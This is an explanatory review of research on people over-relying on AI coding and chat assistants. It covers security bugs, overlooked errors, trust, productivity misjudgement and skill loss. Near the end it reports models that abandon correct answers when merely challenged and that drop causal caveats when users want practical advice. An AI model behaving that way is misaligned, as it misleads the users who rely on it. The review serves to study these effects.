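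*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 58 people, nearly all students, to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Half had a Codex assistant that suggested code as they typed. The researchers then read all the code and counted the security bugs.

Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable margin. They set the margin at 10%. For functions that compiled, they concluded that people with the assistant wrote at most 10% more severe bugs per line than people without it (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

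Programmers with the assistant averaged fewer severe bugs per line. But dividing by lines favours longer code, and they wrote more, an average of 281 lines compared with 248. Per compiling function, they had slightly more severe bugs, 2.21 compared with 2.09. Both differences are small.

### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, of whom 85% were students | 58, nearly all students |
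| Work | Five separate security tasks | Eleven functions of one program |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and C | C |
| Time | Up to two hours | Two weeks |
| Assistant | Answers on request | Suggestions while typing |
| Main measure | Share of secure answers | Severe bugs per line |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. In Python and JavaScript, a secure answer often depended on choosing a suitable library or a well-known safe method. People without the assistant could find one by searching the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that those with it may have searched less. In C, most bugs came from mishandling memory. Students without an assistant already made about two severe bugs per function, so an assistant with similar weaknesses could hardly increase that number.

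Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their own C task either. That result is weak evidence about how often programmers accept wrong answers, because nobody copied the assistant's output on this task. The assistant often produced JavaScript or Go when people wanted C.

Sandoval's participants also had far more time to find mistakes and a set of tests to run. The tests mainly checked whether the functions worked, so they would have helped less in finding security flaws.

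Newer models have replaced Codex, and neither set of percentages applies to them, but some of the difficulty remains. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study based on interviews and coding sessions with professional engineers, still describes assistants as producing code that looks functional but leaves out security measures unless the engineer asks for them.

### One bug from suggestion to finished program

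Sandoval and colleagues logged every suggestion, which makes it possible to trace a single bug. The bug occurs when a program stores the address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If the program later releases that memory, the shopping list points to whatever the computer puts there next.

Of the 29 people with the assistant, 24 had this bug in their finished code. The assistant had suggested it 230 times to 22 of them. They accepted only 53 of those suggestions (23%), but 20 of the 22 accepted at least one.

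The two figures differ so much because the assistant made a new suggestion whenever someone paused. A person who ignored a faulty line ten times and accepted it on the eleventh would have an over-reliance rate of only 9%, but the bug would still be in the program. The rate per person is therefore more informative here. It leaves out the five people whose finished code didn't contain the bug, but even if all five saw and rejected the suggestion, 20 of 27 people (74%) accepted the bug at least once.

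The participants were students working in a difficult language, and the result covers only one type of bug. In seven of the 24 cases, the bug first appeared in the person's own code. Codex continues the text before the cursor, and it then suggested the same mistake to five of these seven people. A programmer could easily take the repetition for confirmation, as with the spreadsheet shading that reflected users' own wrong checkmarks.

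Students wrote 60% of the lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of all bugs, counting every type. The assistant's code was therefore about as faulty as the students' own.

### Overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked people directly whether answers were correct. They first gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time. The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of its answers.

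Twelve people, all but one of them students, then judged answers to eight of these questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human answer in random order, with the same formatting and no labels. They could run the code and search the web, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

Participants in one study failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. This is close to an over-reliance rate, but they only had to judge the answers, not use them. The instruction to look for errors may have made them more careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, or roughly four minutes for each pair of answers. They rated 56 pairs in total, so the estimate is imprecise.

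Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT in 81% of cases, so most of them didn't mistake it for a human expert's. Seven of the 12 said its logical, thorough explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with so few participants they could easily have missed one. The experiment used human answers that Stack Overflow users had accepted, so it can't show whether people would have overlooked as many errors in wrong answers from a person.

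In the same paper, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so about 63% of those preferred would have been wrong if participants had ignored correctness. Participants made so few choices that 77% is not clearly higher.

### What counts as a biased action?

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) examined programming in more natural conditions. The researchers watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour, thinking aloud and using any language model they liked, and interviewed them afterwards.

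The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a recognisable step towards a single goal, such as editing a line, writing a prompt or pasting in a suggestion. With a psychologist's help, they cut a list of 239 biases to 90, then grouped those into 15 categories. Two researchers used the recordings, the participants' comments and the interviews to decide which categories applied to each action, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

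| | Actions involving a language model | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 808 | 1,205 |
| Biased, using the 15 categories | 456 (56.4%) | 527 (43.7%) |
| Biased, using ten older categories | 434 (53.7%) | 515 (42.7%) |
| Later undone or discarded | 238 (29.5%) | 267 (22.2%) |

The counts show that 56.4% of the actions involving a language model were biased, and that 46% of all biased actions involved a language model. The abstract mistakenly gives 56.4% as the second figure.

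Automation bias accounts for only a small part of the 808 actions. It belongs to a category called "suggester preference", which means favouring a more systematic or automated source without evidence that it performs better. This category, which also includes deference to authority, applied to 102 actions (12.6%). The most common category, with 156 actions, was "instant gratification", such as accepting code because it runs now, despite the trouble it may cause later. Other categories can lead people to reject good advice. One participant, for example, dismissed a correct answer after ChatGPT had given an unhelpful one.

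An action labelled as biased wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants later undid 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a language model, compared with 29.5% of all actions that involved one. For suggester preference, the figure was only about 22%. The suggestions may have been good, or people may not have noticed what was wrong with them within the hour. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for a dashboard without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant's code, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors. Running the code was a partial check, but it would have missed any fault that didn't stop the program.

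The study shows an association between language model use and bias, but does not show that one causes the other. Participants chose when to use a model, and they may have done so when the work was hard or unfamiliar, which could itself make biased decisions more likely. The two people with the heaviest development work also had more biased interactions on average. The statistical tests treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people, so a run of biased actions by one person could affect the result considerably.

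The older categories come from a study of programmers who worked without language models, in which 45.7% of actions were biased. Using the same categories, Zhou and colleagues found that 47.1% of actions in their sessions were biased. The studies observed different people, but the similar rates give little reason to think that assistants have made programmers much more biased overall.

### Do programmers question a human partner more?

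In pair programming, two people write and discuss code together at one computer. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared this with programming alongside GitHub Copilot. They randomly assigned 19 students at Saarland University to work in pairs (six pairs) or alone with Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to write the missing functions in a Python password manager. Those working alone spoke their thoughts aloud so that the researchers had a spoken record of both groups.

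The researchers divided each recording into episodes in which somebody needed or shared a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person understood the contribution, and in "trust" if the person accepted it without fully understanding it. One of their examples of trust is "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Other episodes ended because people gave up, got distracted or decided that they didn't need the knowledge.

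The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as with a human partner. But human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, compared with 18 for programmers using Copilot. If the Copilot share had been exactly twice as high, both groups would have had about the same number of trust endings per session, and the human pairs would have differed mainly in having more episodes that ended some other way.

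The difference also has explanations other than greater trust. A human partner can answer questions, but the version of Copilot in this experiment mainly offered code to accept or reject and had no convenient way to ask for an explanation. Although the paper appeared in 2025, this version still ran on Codex. One person did all the classification, and four others checked a random sample.

Welter and colleagues didn't report how many of the trusted suggestions were wrong. Some were useful. Most of the Copilot users forgot that the program had to confirm each change to its database, and in many cases a suggestion reminded them, after which they realised that other functions needed the same step. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the research, attributes the lack of questioning to a degree of complacency.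 That is plausible, but whether the students checked too little depends on how often Copilot was wrong.

### Misjudging how much an assistant helps

Experienced programmers can misjudge an assistant even when they don't accept its errors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

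Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers were selective, accepting fewer than 44% of the code the tools generated, and most said they made major changes to clean it up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output. Becker and colleagues consider the tools' low reliability one likely cause of the slowdown.

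A developer can reject every wrong answer and still lose time. Suppose a developer asks for ten suggestions and spends two minutes requesting and checking each one. Four are right and save four minutes each, and the developer rejects the six wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is zero, but the developer has spent 20 minutes to save 16. Conversely, a developer who accepts every suggestion without reading it may finish early with an over-reliance rate of 100%.

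Developers can spot a wrong answer by running the code or reading it closely, but they can't judge the time saved the same way because they don't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Overestimating the time saved can lead them to use an assistant too often, but it doesn't determine how carefully they check its code.

The slowdown is now out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, and 12% on tasks where the developers had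 predicted a substantial saving. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI helps.

METR believes the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. Others worked on something else while a coding agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

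People still report much larger gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

Data from companies suggest that some of the problems appear later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers collected by the company Faros AI. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. One would expect this if more wrong code were getting through, but the records don't show which bugs came from an assistant or whether anyone had checked the code.

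### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure over-reliance on an assistant directly by putting small faults into working code and counting how many people accept the result. They also have to mix in correct code, or someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that sometimes inserts a small, realistic bug into the code a model returns for a student's prompt. The researchers collected 2,636 sessions with 6,071 student responses to buggy code. Some of the bugs were the model's own mistakes, so the data can be used to compare how students react to planted and natural bugs.

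The system is designed to teach students to review generated code, and the planted bugs come with feedback. A session ends when the student completes the task or gives up. The data are therefore better suited to studying how students respond to a bug than to estimating how often they would miss one without prompting.

Experiments with professionals are also difficult because realistic errors are rare. If 20 programmers each review 30 pieces of code, and 10% of the pieces are faulty, there are only 60 chances to accept a fault. If the programmers accept 40% of the faulty pieces, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, even if every decision is independent. Making half of the code faulty would raise the number of chances to 300 and reduce the margin to under 6 points. But programmers who find a fault in every second piece of code will probably look for more, so the more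 precise figure could underestimate how much they overlook when an assistant is usually right.

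## Are less experienced programmers more easily misled?

Studies that compare people with different amounts of experience don't consistently find that the more experienced ones catch more errors. Inexperience may still explain part of what the experiments on coding assistants found, since most of the participants were students and beginners have great difficulty reading generated code.

A novice might accept wrong code for three reasons. Suppose an assistant writes a function to average a student's marks, but the function divides by one more than the number of marks, so that 60, 70 and 80 give 52.5 instead of 70.

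- The novice may not know what the commands in the function do, and so can't find the fault by reading it.
- The novice could read the function but may not think of checking it, because the program runs and prints a number.
- The novice may notice that 52.5 is lower than every mark, but trust the assistant and look for the mistake elsewhere.

Trusting the assistant despite an odd result is the clearest case of automation bias. Not thinking to check is complacency if the assistant makes errors often enough to warrant checking. Being unable to read the code isn't a form of trust.

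### Can beginners read generated code?

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed one programming course. Each student did five tasks. In each task, they read a description of a function and worked out what it should return for three inputs. They then read a function written by the language model Code Llama and worked out what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions were faulty, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

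Students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the functions. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. A student with two correct outputs out of three still failed the task, so the 32.5% does not measure the share of faults they spotted. Half of the students also reported sometimes recognising that a function was wrong without being able to work out what it would return.

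Zi and colleagues compared each student's answers about the description with their answers about the code to distinguish automation bias from misunderstanding. One function was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "dog" and "cat". A student who misreads this code could give almost any wrong answer, but a student who assumes it works will answer "god" and "tac".

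Of the 32 students, 29 gave the intended output at least once when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code worked.

The comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. A student who can't read a line of code may rely on the description as the best available guess. Eighteen students reported Python features they didn't know, and one of them named "[::-1]", the notation that reverses a word in this function. "At least once" is also an easy threshold to meet, since each student predicted about seven outputs of faulty functions. Students did much better on the correct functions, but they could get those right by repeating their earlier answers without reading the code.

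One student's comment is closer to automation bias. The student noticed that a function did not match the example in the task and concluded that the example was wrong. But nobody in the experiment saw the same code attributed to a person, so the experiment can't show whether students would have trusted a person's code less.

### Does trust predict what novices accept?

If trust is the main reason novices accept wrong code, those who trust an assistant more should accept more of its suggestions. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) tested this in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* with 27 students from introductory courses at two Virginia universities. The students used GitHub Copilot in 2023 or 2024. In each of two 20-minute sessions, they solved as many of eight short Python tasks as they could, and had to pass a set of tests on each task before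 moving to the next.

The students rated their trust in Copilot from 0 to 10 before and after each session. The researchers measured compliance by counting how often a student accepted a suggestion with one of Copilot's built-in controls.

Students' stated trust did not predict compliance. Each additional point of trust was associated with 1% fewer acceptances, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% fewer to 8% more. The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For two students whose trust differs by five points, the interval extends from about 40% fewer acceptances to 50% more.

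Each solved task raised a student's later trust by 0.17 points, but a student had to solve about three tasks for trust not to fall, and half of the sessions ended with two or fewer. Each accepted suggestion was associated with about 2% more solved tasks. Solving more tasks could partly explain the higher acceptance, because a student who reaches more tasks has more code to accept.

Gardella and colleagues think trust may have mattered little because accepting a suggestion carried little risk. Students could run the tests and undo the change if it failed. Perry and colleagues, by contrast, found higher trust among people who wrote insecure answers, whose weaknesses ordinary tests would not have revealed. Trust may matter more when a user has no quick way to find out whether the code is right. The count of accepted suggestions also doesn't separate wrong ones from right ones.

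### What did the first classroom studies find?

The first controlled experiment on learning with a code generator gave little reason for concern. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. The learners attended ten sessions over three weeks. During the training sessions, about half of them could ask Codex to write code. After each writing task, every learner had to modify a correct solution without Codex.

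| Average score | With Codex (33 learners) | Without Codex (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code in training, Codex available | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| Modifying code in training, by hand | 66.2% | 58.4% |
| Writing code a day after training, by hand | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Modifying code a day after training, by hand | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Writing code a week later, by hand | 59.1% | 49.8% |
| Modifying code a week later, by hand | 47.5% | 34.8% |

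Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The learners relied heavily on Codex, submitting its code unchanged in 49% of the tasks where they used it, yet they did no worse without it. The test scores exclude topics that a learner had barely covered, which probably favoured the group without Codex because it got through less of the material.

The regular modifying tasks may have prevented harm, because learners had to work with a correct program by hand soon after each request to Codex. The result may therefore not apply to a course that collects finished programs without making students use the code they generated. Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured learning but did not measure whether learners noticed when Codex was wrong.

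Among learners who scored high on a test before training, those who had used Codex did significantly better on several measures a week later than those who had not. Among learners who scored low, using Codex made little difference to the later tests.

Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *The Widening Gap* after observing 21 students in a first programming course. Each student had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that determines whether a user has entered more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use Copilot and ChatGPT, and their instructor had often shown the class misleading answers from both. The researchers recorded what the students said and where they looked.

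All but one of the students finished a working program, but ten had difficulties such as misunderstanding the task or losing track of what they were doing. One counted odd and even numbers instead of negative and positive ones, then accepted long blocks of code that Copilot suggested for the wrong problem. Copilot's help was based on the student's own mistake, as were the spreadsheet shading and Codex's repeated bugs. In another case, Copilot introduced the mistake by suggesting a running total that the task did not need.

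The tools sometimes hid gaps in understanding. One student, whose final program passed every test, copied a solution from ChatGPT and then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" Another said that ChatGPT had helped to "validate" their own problem solving, although it had supplied the solution. According to Prather and colleagues, the students without such difficulties mostly used the tools to write code they already had in mind, and ignored wrong suggestions.

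The paper reports that students with difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the others. These averages match its data for individual students only if the one student who failed to finish, who had five difficulties, is counted as having none. With that student in the right group, the figures are 32.5% and 25.1%. Acceptance rates among students with difficulties ranged from 17% to 53%. None of these rates include code that students copied from ChatGPT.

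The study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the tools widened the gap between stronger and weaker students. Students with lower grades took longer to finish, but they probably would have without AI too. The tools may even have narrowed the gap in finished programs while leaving a large gap in understanding.

### When do hints written by language models mislead?

Language models can also give a hint instead of a full solution. A hint leaves more of the work to the student, but a beginner may find it hard to tell whether the hint leads toward a correct solution.

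In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) offered hints written by GPT-4 in an online master's course on data science. Thirty-four students rated 139 hints as helpful or unhelpful. Two experienced teachers later judged the same hints, calling a hint high-quality only if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and did not give away too much of the solution.

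| | Experts: high quality | Experts: low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Students: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Students: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students and experts disagreed about 48 hints (34.5%). The students found 11 of the 34 low-quality hints helpful. Most of these were partly incorrect, and Phung and colleagues suggest that students may have used the correct parts to repair their programs. The ratings can't show whether any student also followed the incorrect parts.

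Disagreement in the other direction was more common. Students rejected 37 of the 105 high-quality hints as unhelpful, about a third. In ten of these cases, they seem to have wanted more detail than the experts thought they should get. In eight, the hint did not address the student's concern. For example, one student who was trying to combine several sheets of data got a hint about the file's location. These students weren't necessarily wrong, because the experts' criteria did not include whether a hint answered the student's question.

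A correct hint can also mislead someone who lacks the knowledge to apply it. In *Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints*, Birillo, Rostovskii and colleagues (2026) recorded how 34 students used a hint system while learning Kotlin, which was new to them. The system first gave a hint in words, and students could then ask for the code. One hint told a student to create a variable without giving it a starting value. Kotlin allows this if the program sets the value later, but the student didn't know that and needed several attempts to write a version that worked.

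Hints in words alone can be especially hard to apply. Birillo and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which 12 students thought aloud while using different kinds of hints. General advice in words was sometimes unhelpful or even misleading, and adding a code example seemed to help. More explicit help may therefore mislead beginners less, although it also leaves them less to work out.

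The Kotlin students pressed the button to accept a code hint 299 times and the button to decline one only 18 times. These counts don't show that the students were uncritical, because the buttons record only part of what they did. Two of the six students interviewed preferred to apply code hints by hand, sometimes so that they could use only the part they wanted. Two others changed their programs slightly to get several versions of a hint, then combined them. However, all six had finished every project, so struggling students may not handle poor hints as well.

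### Do experienced programmers catch more errors?

Gardella and colleagues cite two studies that compare people with different amounts of experience. Amoozadeh and colleagues found that students in an earlier computing course trusted coding assistants more than those in a later course. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with more security experience tended to use less of the assistant's code, perhaps because they trusted the assistant less or were more confident in their own ability.

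*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised study of AI assistance in two courses, one on Python. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and looks for signs of AI use in how they practised. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers who were learning a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was unfamiliar to them.

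| Study | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced or weaker people at a disadvantage** | | |
| Prather and colleagues | Students with and without difficulties | Those with difficulties accepted more suggestions |
| Amoozadeh and colleagues | Students in earlier and later courses | Those in the earlier course trusted assistants more |
| Perry and colleagues | People with less and more security experience | Those with less experience used more of the assistant's code |
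| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Learners with lower and higher scores before training | Those with lower scores gained less from Codex |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* | Codeforces users outside and inside elite contest teams | Signs of AI use went with slower improvement only outside the teams |
| **No clear difference** | | |
| Zi and colleagues | Students with different programming experience | Similar success in predicting what code returns |
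| Kabir and colleagues | People less and more familiar with a topic | No significant link with overlooking ChatGPT's errors |
| Mukhtar and colleagues | All participants and those with over a year of Excel experience | The checker reduced the number of faults found in both |
| *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* | Python students with less and more prior knowledge | AI raised assignment scores by similar amounts |
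| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers with 1–3, 4–6 and 7 or more years of experience | Lower quiz scores with AI at every level |
| **Stronger people at a disadvantage** | | |
| Li and colleagues | Students expecting an A and those expecting a B or C | Those expecting an A noticed fewer undeserved passes |

The results that suggest novices are more easily misled concern trust, the use of suggestions, or how much people learned, and none of them measures the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. Kabir et al., Mukhtar et al. and Li et al. did count overlooked errors, and none found that experience or ability clearly protected people.

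These studies are weak tests of the effect of experience, though. Kabir and colleagues had only 12 participants. Li and colleagues compared students within a single course, and everyone in the experiment by Zi and colleagues had taken only one course. No study in the table gave beginners and experienced professionals the same wrong code. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced radiologists did, so a study of programmers with a wider range of experience might find the same.

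Experienced programmers might accept more wrong answers than beginners even if they are better at spotting errors, because they ask for help with harder problems, which the assistant gets wrong more often. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of beginners' exercises wrong and beginners accept 60% of these errors. They would accept 12 wrong answers per 1,000 exercises. If the assistant gets 10% of professionals' tasks wrong and professionals accept 25% of these errors, they would accept 25 wrong answers per 1,000 tasks.

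### Does relying on help weaken the ability to check later?

Using an assistant could also keep people from gaining the experience they need to check its output. Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They gave the programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

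The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it scored 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is statistically significant either way (p = 0.01). People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant.

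The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Programmers need this skill to check code an assistant writes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned it by making more errors during the tasks and having to resolve them alone.

Experience did not clearly protect participants. Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior", but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. Among the most experienced programmers, those with AI also scored lower on average than those without it. Only four people had three years' experience or less, so the study provides little evidence on whether AI lowers beginners' scores more.

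How people used the assistant mattered. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 people in the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
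| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations preserves learning, because people chose their own approach, and those who already understood the ideas may have found it easier to ask good questions. The people who kept asking the assistant to check their code scored lowest.

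An earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger gap in quiz scores, but many in the group without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio. The closest to an independent replication is an experiment by Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*. They gave computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 of them.

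| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The students with ChatGPT wrote better programs but remembered less about them. Neither group forgot much over the two days, so the difference arose during the work. Some of the recall questions covered details of the submitted code, and people remember code better if they wrote it themselves. Bergh and colleagues did not test debugging, so their result supports only part of Shen and Tamkin's.

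Evidence from other settings is mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* found that most Codeforces users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but these users may have differed in other ways. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most junior developers said that learning with AI was shallower. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 667 people solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for the first 11 problems, and nobody had help on the last three. Those who had been given GPT-5 did worse on the last three.

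*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found the opposite. One study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Some students broke the rules of the first test, but excluding them in three different ways still left a benefit of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations.

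How people used the help may explain much of the disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that assistance often improves immediate work but leaves people's later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, depending on the design of the interaction. The programmers learning Trio had one short session and were told to hurry, whereas the children using Codex had several sessions and had to modify a program by hand after every writing task.

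None of the programming experiments later asked participants to review incorrect code from an assistant. People who score lower on debugging questions would plausibly overlook more errors in generated code, but this is an inference. If it is right, the problem could reinforce itself, because programmers who find too few errors to make checking worth the time have reason to stop checking, and then get even less practice at finding errors.

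## What does a conversational assistant change?

A programmer who doubts an assistant's answer can ask it another question, whereas one who doubts a coloured cell or a mark has to look for evidence elsewhere. Asking seems to take little effort, but it helps the programmer check the answer only if the next reply contains evidence that the first one lacked.

| | Coloured cell | Pass mark | Chat answer |
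|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance when wrong | The same as when right | The same as when right | Usually as fluent as a right answer, but it may contradict itself |
| Explanation | None for the individual cell | Often none, sometimes a model answer | Almost always, and it supports the answer whether right or wrong |
| Questions from the user | Not possible | Only to the teaching staff | Possible at once, but the same model replies |
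| Error rate | Fixed until someone changes the tool, so users could learn it | Fixed until someone changes the grader or the tests | Varies with the topic, the wording and the model |
| Cost of checking | Reading a formula, or all the uncoloured ones | Comparing answers or writing another test | Following an argument, running code or looking up a source |

The table describes a checker like the one Mukhtar and colleagues tested. *What You See Is What You Test* was closer to a chat assistant in one respect, because its advice depended on what the user had told it.

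Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, writes that language models, unlike older sources of automated advice, explain their answers fluently and use the same tone on every subject. An assistant may be reliable on loops and unreliable on an obscure library, but users can't tell the difference from its tone.

### One wrong answer and "Are you sure?"

Suppose a student writes a function to count how many marks are passes, where 50 or more is a pass:

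```
1  def count_passes(marks):
2      count = 0
3      for mark in marks:
4          if mark > 50:
5              count = count + 1
6      return count
```

A test with the marks 40, 50 and 60 should give 2, but the function returns 1. The fault is in line 4, which needs ">=" instead of ">". When the student asks why the test fails, the assistant confidently blames line 2, saying that the count should start at 1 because the loop misses the first pass.

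The explanation is false, but the change makes the test pass. However, the function would now return 2 instead of 1 for the marks 40 and 60. The student is uneasy and asks, "Are you sure?"

| Reply | What it tells the student | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, line 2 is the cause | The assistant gives the same answer twice | Whether the answer is right |
| Yes, with a longer explanation | There are more claims to compare with the code | Whether those claims are true |
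| Sorry, the cause is line 5 | At least one of the two answers is wrong | Which one, or whether both are |
| Yes, the test passes after the change | The repair works for 40, 50 and 60 | Whether it works for other marks |

When an assistant repeats its answer after being questioned, that can add little evidence that the answer is right, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose the assistant names the right line in 80 of 100 cases. When the student asks "Are you sure?", it keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The repeated answers are then right in 72 of 88 cases, or about 82%, compared with 80% before the question. The assistant changes its answer in the other 12 cases, and in eight of those its first answer was right.

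A student who challenges an assistant's answer may not get a better one. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without new information led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. If that holds here, a student who always accepts the second answer ends up with 72 right answers instead of 80.

Running the changed function with the marks 40 and 60 would take seconds and expose the mistake. But the student has to think of trying a second set of marks, and the passing test gives them no reason to.

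### How wording and length change trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers to general knowledge and exam questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers also calculated the probability that the model assigned to the answer, which chatbot users normally don't see.

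When one answer was right and another was wrong, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence of the wording (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They told them apart 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence, which is no real difference.

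*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

Relying on such phrases is sensible if the assistant uses them accurately. Okumura's experiments with four models from 2026 suggest that the models' caution depends heavily on what the user asks for. Each model received statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed out this limitation in 92% to 100% of replies when the request called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it called for practical advice. A short request to reconsider the causal relationship brought the caution back in 71% to 100% of cases.

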